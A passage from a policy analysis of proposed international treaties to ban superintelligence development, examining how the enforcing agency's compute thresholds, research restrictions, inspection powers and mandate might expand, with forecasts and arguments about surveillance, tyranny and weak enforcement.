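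The limit of 16 is tentative. A note in the book's draft treaty explains that it is twice the limit the book itself calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues expect that the agency may have to lower it to eight.

The drafts also restrict research that could make AI more capable or cheaper to train.

### Who can tighten the limits

In both drafts, the agency's director-general can change the FLOP thresholds, the size at which a cluster is covered, and the boundaries of restricted research. If waiting would pose a security risk, the change takes effect immediately but lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it.

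This is a sunset clause, but most scares last longer than a month, so the council would usually vote while its members were still frightened, as the Security Council did with its al-Qaida sanctions in January 2002.

In the book's draft, the council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten that the other parties help to elect. No member has a veto. The council needs a quorum of ten and decides by a majority of those present and voting, so six votes can keep a change in force even if the United States and China both object. Six members can also defeat a change by staying away, because the remaining nine are too few for a vote.

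The council in the MIRI agreement starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must agree to any decision. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The two governments would find this arrangement much easier to accept than one in which other countries could outvote them, but those other countries would have less reason to like it.

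| Change | Book's draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a limit, first 30 days | Director-general alone | Director-general alone |
| The same change after 30 days | Majority of council members present and voting | United States and China together |
| New ways of monitoring chips | Staff, with a council majority | Staff, unless the United States or China objects |
| New purpose | All parties | United States and China together |
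| Date on which an approved change lapses | None | None |

Both drafts make it easier to tighten limits than to loosen them. The emergency power would almost always be used to tighten, because a delay in relaxing a limit is hardly ever a security risk. Under the book's draft, exempting medical AI or self-driving cars takes a two-thirds vote, while lowering a threshold takes only a simple majority. Under the MIRI agreement, either government can block a return to looser rules. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. The same condition produced the ratchet in the two-member model.

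Neither draft stops a director-general from reissuing a change after it lapses. Under the MIRI agreement this hardly matters, because each government can veto what the staff decide. Under the book's draft, the council's main remedy would be to dismiss the director-general, which takes a two-thirds vote.

The drafts differ most on new purposes. The book's draft requires every party to accept an amendment, but one recommended by the council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so silence counts as consent, as in the UN's sanctions committees. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China can amend anything, including the purpose of an article, without a vote by the other parties. They only have to send the others the text and an explanation.

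Changes to the thresholds, the cluster size and the research limits are not amendments, so they do not need the parties' consent under either draft. A country that objected to a lower threshold could not refuse it the way Brazil refused the IAEA's Additional Protocol. It would have to comply or leave, unless it sat on the two-member council and could veto the change.

### Duration, review and withdrawal

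Once the council approves a change, the change remains in force until someone changes it again. Both treaties have unlimited duration. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but nothing would expire if they failed to agree.

The agency would produce much of the evidence for its own expansion. It could test any model trained within the limits, and the results would inform decisions about whether to revise those limits. Its staff would choose the tests, carry them out and propose the changes. Governments might receive only a summary of the results. Barnett and Finnemore describe this kind of expert authority, and a government without its own AI specialists would find it hard to dispute.

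Scher and colleagues say the restrictions might end once a research field has a years-long record of solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and there are strong controls on misuse. They add that world leaders may also want solutions to unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability before lifting the ban. But these conditions appear only in the accompanying discussion, and the articles specify no test for ending the ban.

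Either government on the two-member council could therefore veto an end to the ban because of unemployment, long after researchers had learned to control superintelligence. No one is likely to declare unemployment solved. The agency would then be serving a new purpose without any amendment to the treaty.

A country can leave on 12 months' notice, but it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues concede that these demands go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. After leaving, the country is still subject to "protective actions", which range from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

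In both drafts, lowering a limit also widens the range of activities that members may attack. Unauthorized AI development that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and members may use force to stop such attempts, even in non-member countries. The force must be necessary and proportionate, and the council reviews each case, though the review may come only after the strike.

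### Why the limits would have to fall

An agency with the power to expand may seldom or never use it, as with the IAEA board's power to lengthen its list of equipment. An AI agency would probably have more reason to use such a power, because AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb hardly changes.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If the agency wanted to keep ruling out the same abilities, it would have to lower its limits just as fast:

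limit after *t* years = starting limit ÷ 3^*t*

| Years after the start | Cluster limit, in H100s | Ban on training above | Time for 16 H100s to reach that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |

The cluster limit would reach a single chip after about two and a half years. After a little over four years, the ban would cover training runs that needed no permission at the start. If the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium had fallen at this rate, its inspectors would have been looking for 100 grams after four years.

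According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. If the cluster limit fell to a third of its level each year, it would reach the capacity of a single home computer between three and a half and about four and a half years after the start.

The agency would not have to lower the training limit on its first day, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level they consider dangerous, partly to leave room for better algorithms. But that margin shrinks with each year of negotiation. If algorithms have kept improving at the same rate, a training run of 10^24 operations can now achieve about what 3 × 10^24 could when they wrote in 2025. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, which their limit would have ruled out.

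The rate is uncertain. If the necessary computation fell only by half each year, the cluster limit would take four years to drop from 16 chips to one. If it fell tenfold each year, the limit would take about 14 months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress. A jump of that size would cut a 16-chip limit to about two, and the director-general's emergency power seems well suited to such a case.

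More recent evidence suggests that better methods still matter a lot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable models, holding constant how well they predicted text before their final stage of training. Their scores on a broad index of benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. This shows that models' abilities can keep improving even when their text prediction before that final stage does not. But the result doesn't measure how fast the required computation falls, so it cannot replace the threefold figure in the formula.

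Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers could also spread a large training run over several modest data centres, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones.

Lower chip limits would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100. The starting limit of 16 is already in the range where inspectors would struggle, and each cut would add more places that they could not search. The agency could end up with a large formal mandate that many people ignore.

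### Why the drafts restrict research

If algorithms kept improving, widely available consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and consider it morally undesirable to try, so their draft would restrict research on algorithms instead. It avoids one later expansion, into people's homes, by giving the agency a mandate that covers research as well as hardware from the start.

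The draft treaties also provide for expansion because a sudden breakthrough could defeat the monitoring with little warning, and because an approach to AI outside today's machine learning might need few or no specialized chips, which would make counting chips useless.

Both drafts cover research on better training methods, training across scattered computers, and designing or manufacturing better AI chips. The agency's research division sorts this research into a controlled category, which it monitors, and a forbidden one. States must not fund, publish or teach forbidden research.

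The book's draft covers any improvement to the methods behind leading models, as well as all research into AI other than machine learning. The MIRI agreement covers only work that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine inspections, and it expressly permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery.

The narrower wording still leaves the agency a lot of discretion. Its research division may revise the definition of restricted research as conditions change, under the same approval rules as for the thresholds. People can agree on whether a training run used more than 10^24 operations, but they may well disagree about whether a mathematical result "materially" advances towards superintelligence. The IAEA's agreements avoid most such disputes by naming a material, but there is no equivalent for research.

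Scher and colleagues already name some candidates for later inclusion, such as research into brain-inspired AI, if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence, and research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. The second could bring in companies that design graphics cards for video games. Both additions would extend the ban's reach without changing its purpose.

The better the research limits worked, the more they would relieve the pressure on the thresholds. In a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take ten years instead of one at the 10% level, and the 16-chip limit would take 25 years to shrink to a single chip. At the 1% level, the limit would take 250 years to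 shrink that far.

Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI systems could do some of the work. But even if the result is only roughly right, it matters for the forecast, because the agency would have little technical reason to keep lowering its thresholds if the research ban succeeded. If the ban failed, the agency would have to police research more closely, lower the thresholds, or both.

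### How inspectors would check research

A laboratory's ideas are much harder to inspect than its chips. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of these innovations using less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half the cluster limit in the draft treaties. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

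Two facts make the task less difficult. First, a secret project would eventually need a lot of chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important ideas show their value only at scale. Second, skilled people are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A broader definition would include many more people. About 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. An agency that began with the technical staff of the top AI companies would have to decide how many people in these larger groups it also needed to cover.

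Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make cheating harder. They fall into four groups.

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, spying, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Known AI companies and researchers | Resident auditors, automatic review of program code, monitoring software on work computers, review of papers before publication |
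| Declared chips | Checks for new methods in training runs, automatic screening of what users ask AI models and what the models answer |
| Spread of know-how | Keeping algorithms secret, preventing AI systems that can do AI research |

Some of these methods have precedents. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a plant's staff. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects, and automated checks to work best at known companies. Several of the other methods would need years of development.

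The two treaty drafts would already allow some of this. They provide for interviews with people who used to do restricted research, auditors inside selected organizations, and monitoring of researchers' employment. The book's draft would also let the agency track researchers' whereabouts, but the MIRI agreement does not include this power.

Screening what people ask AI models is probably the most far-reaching item on Scher's list. To work well, it would have to cover nearly all the relevant chips, and so a large share of the public's AI use. AI companies already run similar filters to catch forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to these filters would be fairly easy. Adding other subjects would be about as easy. The FATF expanded in a similar way, by having banks that already watched for drug money also watch for money tied to other crimes.

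Scher warns that bad actors could misuse such tools for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could apply them badly. Whistleblower schemes carry little of this risk. Other methods would need very careful design, which the paper leaves to later work.

If AI systems come to do most AI research, as Scher thinks they may within several years, inspectors would have to find systems that are easy to copy and hard to detect, especially if they are small enough to run on a home computer. People object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers, though. The agency might then need to watch fewer scientists and more computers, which would renew the pressure to lower the chip limit, a pressure the research ban was supposed to remove.

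### Limits that are meant to rise

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, have proposed limits that would loosen over time. Their *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

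OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that each company would promise not to cross a given level until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. The company could then move up to the next level.

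A perplexity limit has one clear advantage over a FLOP threshold. When developers make the first stage of training more efficient, they can build a better model with the same computation. Perplexity reflects that improvement, because the better model predicts text better, while the amount of computation does not. A comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes roughly this argument for using perplexity over computation alone. An agency that used a perplexity limit would have less reason to keep tightening it.

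But perplexity doesn't capture what developers add in the later stages of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. He values perplexity as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. If Ivanov's estimate for open models also holds for the leading companies, a fixed limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Someone would eventually have to tighten the limit or add a second measure.

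A perplexity limit might also require more intrusive inspections. Inspectors can start enforcing a FLOP threshold by counting chips and the hours they run, but to check a model's perplexity they would have to run the model or trust the company's own figures.

The two approaches differ most in how limits are loosened. The draft treaties require a council vote to loosen the rules, but they don't oblige the council to do so on any particular evidence. OpenAI's plan lets a company go further once it demonstrates the required safeguards, so it is less likely to leave a restriction in force after the reason for it has gone. As Kaplan describes the plan, though, companies would adopt the limits themselves, which gives them an interest in finding their own safeguards adequate.

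Governments could combine the two by writing into a treaty the tests a developer must pass before each limit rises. Someone would still have to judge whether a developer had passed. If the United States and China had to agree on that, either could block an increase by disputing the result, and the limit would then work like a permanent ban.

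## What the record predicts for an AI-ban agency

The IAEA, the FATF and the Security Council's al-Qaida committee all expanded with the approval of the governments that ran them. They differ more in what limited their expansion.

| Body | Trigger | Who pushed | What grew | Who enforces | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea | Governments, with proposals from staff | Means and reach | States and the Security Council | Each state's right to refuse the new protocol |
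| FATF | September 11, the financial crisis, the bitcoin boom | Mostly G7 and G20 governments | All four kinds | National regulators and banks | Complaints about side effects, slowly |
| Al-Qaida sanctions | Embassy bombings, then September 11 | The United States, with the rest of the Council | Reach and life | UN member states and their banks | European courts and campaigners |

The checks on each body's expansion depended on whom it affected. Wider nuclear inspections burdened states, which could refuse them. The al-Qaida sanctions list hurt named people, who could sue in Europe. The FATF's rule on charities hurt groups that had no vote and no obvious court to turn to, and FATF members took 22 years to finish correcting it.

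An AI-ban agency would at first mostly burden large technology companies. They have lawyers and access to ministers, so they would quickly resist its early mistakes, at least in countries with independent courts. As the agency tightened its limits, more of the burden would fall on small firms, university laboratories and eventually the owners of ordinary computers. They would complain less effectively until there were enough of them to swing an election.

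### Predictions for the first ten years

The predictions below assume that the United States and China run the agency together, as in the MIRI agreement, and that it survives for ten years. The percentages are rough judgements, because no one has a reliable estimate of how often enforcement bodies' mandates expand.

| Kind | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
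| Reach | The agency lowers a limit or restricts more kinds of research | 85% | Computing needs keep falling, but the limits stay the same for five years |
| Means | Inspectors gain a power that the treaty did not give them | 75% | Someone else uncovers a project that inspectors missed, and five years later they have no new powers |
| Life | If the ban has an end date, governments renew it at least once | 70% | The ban lapses while either government still thinks superintelligence is dangerous |
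| Purpose, within AI | The agency takes on another AI problem, such as cyberattacks | 45% | A major AI-assisted attack happens, and governments give the job to someone else |
| Purpose, outside AI | The agency takes on a problem that has little to do with AI | 10% | It does so within the first few years, which would suggest that 10% was too low |

The prediction about reach is the safest because it depends least on history. The draft treaties already let the agency tighten its limits, and better algorithms would give it a reason to. The prediction about means relies on the history of two inspectorates, the IAEA and the OPCW, and on the guess that somebody will catch a government or company cheating within ten years.

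The historical record is more mixed on how long a ban would last. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett separates moratoriums that authorities soon lifted from those that became indefinite bans. Scientists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and resumed it the next year, after agreeing on safety rules. From 2014 to 2017, the US paused funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Those pauses ended when there were rules for the work, and rules for building superintelligence safely would be much harder to write. But either government could end a ban with an expiry date by refusing to renew it, so 70% seems high enough.

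The historical rate for task-specific organizations implies about a 20% chance that the agency would be given a new purpose within ten years. For a purpose outside AI, about 10% seems reasonable, because Washington and Beijing would both have to agree and each has its own agencies for crime, health and trade.

The agency is much more likely to take on a second purpose within AI, partly because supporters of a ban have different reasons for wanting one. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce unemployment, misuse and the risk of war, and that people who don't worry about losing control of AI may support it anyway. After a serious cyberattack, some of those supporters would probably ask why inspectors who were already inside the data centres hadn't looked for the software behind it.

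### Why an AI agency might grow faster

Estimates of how fast AI's computing needs fall vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study estimating that they fall by a factor of roughly two to six a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, gives a range of three to 60. At a factor of 60 a year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about eight months to keep pace.

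A ban might itself slow this trend. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms may come from larger training runs, because some methods save more computation at larger scales. The computing budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the period measured. If the paper is right, a treaty that capped training runs would also slow some of the progress that makes lower caps necessary. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also expects progress to slow during a pause, though he warns that AI systems doing the research could speed it up again.

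The agency's subject would also have less stable boundaries than the IAEA's. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI because AI is essentially software, has uses throughout society, and has no equivalent of bomb material. That conclusion is too strong while the most capable models still need thousands of specialized chips, but it becomes more convincing as that number falls.

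Another boundary separates training a model from using it. The MIRI agreement concentrates on training because its drafters assumed that nobody had yet built a dangerous model. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, explained that once such models exist, limits on training are no longer enough, because they don't stop people from using a model they already have. The agency would then have to control what people run on their chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. If governments create the agency after dangerous models exist, they may have to give it those powers from the start.

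Officials who believe that one missed project could kill everyone would find it hard to refuse the agency anything, and almost any inspection would seem justified to them. Carlsmith offers a partial counterargument, which is that delay has risks too. Suppose that other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilization, and that safe superintelligence would remove them. Another year of delay is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks that a ban could easily pass this test for some years, though maybe not for decades. The draft treaties include no test of this kind for ending a ban.

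### Why it might grow more slowly

Mistrust between the two leading members would limit some kinds of mandate expansion. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was complying, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead.

Lowering a training limit binds both countries and exposes few secrets, but letting inspectors read program code could expose valuable methods. Carlsmith explains that within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator and reasonably expect them to stay secret. If the United States showed the same material to an international body with Chinese staff, it would assume that the methods would soon reach Chinese laboratories. The agency is therefore more likely to gain new powers to count chips than to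 examine algorithms, even though examining algorithms would be more useful for enforcing a research ban.

The vetoes protect only the two governments that hold them. Those governments could easily agree on stricter rules for everyone else, much as the five recognized nuclear powers accept inspection only where they choose. An expansion that burdens only third countries is probably the easiest kind to negotiate.

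The agency would also depend on states to use force. In Scher's account, national police would find undeclared chips and national intelligence services would look for secret projects. This limits the agency, but some of the expansion of powers would then happen in national law, which an international inspectorate has little control over. A government that wanted to search its critics' computers could cite the treaty, just as some governments cited the FATF's standards when they closed charities.

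Industry would oppose the agency more strongly than in most earlier cases. Scher compares AI with the gases that the Montreal Protocol banned to protect the ozone layer. The market for those gases was worth about $10 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Comparing a market with a company's share value exaggerates the gap, but Scher still estimates that the AI industry is more than ten times as large.

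Taken together, these differences make growth in reach more likely than the older cases suggest, and growth into subjects outside AI less likely.

### Would AI monitoring remove the old limits?

Earlier enforcement bodies had few people. Ten experts monitor the al-Qaida sanctions, and the IAEA has to choose which plants to visit. The FATF and the Security Council made up for this by making banks do the checking. An agency that used AI could do much more of the checking itself.

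Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI companies send 100 million conversations a day for screening, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand. If one person can check 100 flagged conversations a day, the agency needs 1,000 reviewers to handle the 100,000 false alarms. If a second AI system correctly dismisses 99% of the false alarms, 1,000 are left each day, and ten reviewers are enough. A staff no larger than the al-Qaida monitoring team could then oversee a large share of the world's AI use.

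So AI monitoring would largely remove the limit on staff for any data the agency already receives, but not the limit on access. The IAEA's trouble in Iran is that the government keeps inspectors out, and better software wouldn't change that. AI monitoring would therefore expand the agency's powers most in countries whose governments cooperate, and least in those most likely to hide something.

Large surveillance programmes need many employees, some of whom may object or talk to journalists. An agency with only ten reviewers would also lose this unplanned safeguard. Hardly anyone would know what the software was searching for, and someone could redirect it from AI research to political protest with a short instruction.

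Carlsmith thinks AI could help make a ban feasible, and suggests also using it to design better safeguards, such as independent oversight bodies, transparency rules and sunset clauses. But he finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms "extremely scary", even if AI systems protect people's privacy. The AI doing the monitoring would also have to be trustworthy, which is awkward for an agency that exists because people can't be sure of controlling AI. The agency could use older, weaker models, which the draft treaties still allow.

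### The fear of oppressive control

The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib (2005), takes some comfort from the short lives of the main totalitarian regimes. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin's death, and China relaxed after Mao's. Caplan argues that free countries outside these regimes helped to undermine them, and that a world government would leave no countries outside it to do the same. In Econlib (2008), he describes a scenario in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government", which then turns totalitarian.

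Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That figure covers every route to such a government, not just an AI ban.

Adam Thierer, then at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is more concerned with surveillance. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he argues that because the same basic science supports good and bad uses, the authorities would have to watch scientists constantly and judge every possible use of their work. He expects this to discourage useful research and allow "highly repressive state controls" on communication and movement. He also thinks global surveillance would be unworkable because no international body could persuade every country to accept it.

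These two complaints can both be true. A system can fail to catch determined violators and still heavily burden everyone else, as critics say the FATF's rules do.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose similarly doubts that countries would agree to a worldwide pause and thinks that the institutions needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

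The three arguments reinforce each other. As computing gets cheaper, the authorities enforcing a ban have to monitor more and more ordinary machines. The ban has to cover every country, so people who suffer under it can't "vote with their feet". The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* considers this inability to leave a main danger of any world government. And the authorities never have to stop monitoring, because the threat of superintelligence never visibly passes.

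The weak point in the argument is the step from surveillance to a single ruler. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. An agency run by two rivals is poorly suited to that, because each would resist the other's dominance. It is easier to imagine the two governments, or others, using the ban as an excuse for surveillance at home. That could be very bad for the people being watched, but it would leave in place the outside rivals that Caplan's argument relies on.

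Caplan and Thierer were also criticizing something larger than the MIRI agreement. Caplan wrote about world government, and Thierer about proposals by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that included worldwide surveillance. MIRI's draft leaves armies and police with states. But if the agreement could not work without worldwide surveillance, the criticism would apply to it too. Carlsmith estimates that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing alone, without policing everybody's research.

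### MIRI's reply

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, including concentrating chips in monitored sites and tracking researchers, but they argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company learned to build and control superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. A ban would give societies time to prepare institutions that could share or restrain that power.

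Scher and colleagues also point out that governments already have comparable powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of some nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest joint control by several countries, narrow authority and transparency.

A dangerous policy can still be safer than the alternative, so comparing the two is the right way to argue for the agency. But the argument works only if the agency's authority stays narrow, which the draft treaty does not guarantee. A fair comparison would consider what the agency might become after decades of growth, as well as the agency the treaty describes.

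MIRI's reply is also in some tension with its main case for a ban. A few people can rule through superintelligence only if they can control it, and MIRI expects that they could not. If MIRI is right, the main danger of doing nothing is extinction, and the risk of a small group ruling the world adds little to that danger. People who are more optimistic about controlling AI have more reason to worry about who controls it, but less reason to want a total ban.

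AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers an alternative to both a ban and unrestrained development. It proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Peace would depend on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which rivals could destroy one another's data centres. The plan might be less stable than a ban, but it spreads power more widely and has a target date for ending the delay.

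Carlsmith is less sure than MIRI that restraint would reduce the concentration of power. Restraint could give societies time to build checks and balances. But rivals can't easily agree on a neutral body to approve new AI systems, so an international regime might merge AI development into one joint project or depend on one country's military strength. Either arrangement would concentrate more power than an inspectorate would.

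### The case that weak enforcement is the likelier failure

People often propose the IAEA as a model for governing AI. In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Akash Wasil values the agency's inspections but stresses that it can do little without the great powers.

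Wasil's examples all end with a large state deciding the outcome. The Iran nuclear deal weakened badly after the United States left. The OPCW found that Syria had broken the ban on chemical weapons and suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stronger action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

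Events since Wasil wrote have strengthened the argument, especially the collapse of inspections in Iran. An AI-ban agency would be in a worse position than the IAEA in one respect, because accusing the United States or China of cheating would mean accusing one of the two governments that run it.

Weak enforcement would also do more harm under an AI ban. The nuclear treaty survived North Korea's bomb because one more country with a few weapons is dangerous but does not make the treaty useless. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single successful violation of an AI ban could cause human extinction. Wasil's standard is more modest. He expects compliance to rise and fall, and wants agreements to give safety researchers more time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. An imperfect agency could still do that if it made secret projects slow and expensive.

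Over the first ten years, weak enforcement is more likely than lasting worldwide oppression, because it requires only one great power to lose interest or cheat, while oppression requires several unlikely steps. An agency could also be too weak to inspect a great power's military laboratory but strong enough to harass a university in a small country. This outcome would fit the record best, since older enforcement bodies have had far more trouble with great powers and their allies than with countries that have few allies.

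### How much expansion reveals about tyranny

An early expansion of the agency's mandate would be only weak evidence that it was on its way to oppression, though it would probably convince critics. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of AI bans turn into oppressive regimes, and that expansion occurs in 95% of those and 80% of the rest. Seeing an expansion would then raise the probability of oppression from 5% to about 6%.

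Out of 10,000 such bans, 500 would turn oppressive, and 475 of those would expand. Of the other 9,500, 7,600 would also expand. The chance that an expanding ban is one of the oppressive ones is therefore:

475 ÷ (475 + 7,600) ≈ 6%

Expansion raises the estimated chance of oppression by about one percentage point, because it is nearly as common in harmless regimes as in harmful ones. Its absence would be more informative. Only 25 of the oppressive bans would show no expansion, compared with 1,900 of the others, so the chance of oppression would fall to about 1.3%.

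Some kinds of expansion deserve more attention because they are much rarer in harmless regimes. The percentages in this table are also invented, and each row starts again from 5%.

| What people observe | Share of oppressive bans | Share of other bans | Chance of oppression afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any expansion | 95% | 80% | 6% |
| A purpose outside AI | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Screening of AI use for political opinions | 60% | 5% | 39% |
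| The agency's own armed police | 30% | 1% | 61% |

Armed police would end the agency's dependence on states, and political screening would help a government suppress resistance. Both correspond to steps on 80,000 Hours' list. A ban on researchers moving abroad would be another serious warning sign, because it would remove an escape route. The probabilities of these measures can't simply be multiplied, because a regime that adopts one is more likely to adopt the others.

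The strongest signs would probably also come late, when they would be hard to reverse. Giving the agency a purpose outside AI would be a weaker sign than giving it armed police, but under either draft treaty it would normally require a formal amendment, which governments and journalists could see and oppose before the agency acted on it. Screening for political opinions might require only a software change, so outsiders would need to be able to inspect what the software screens for.
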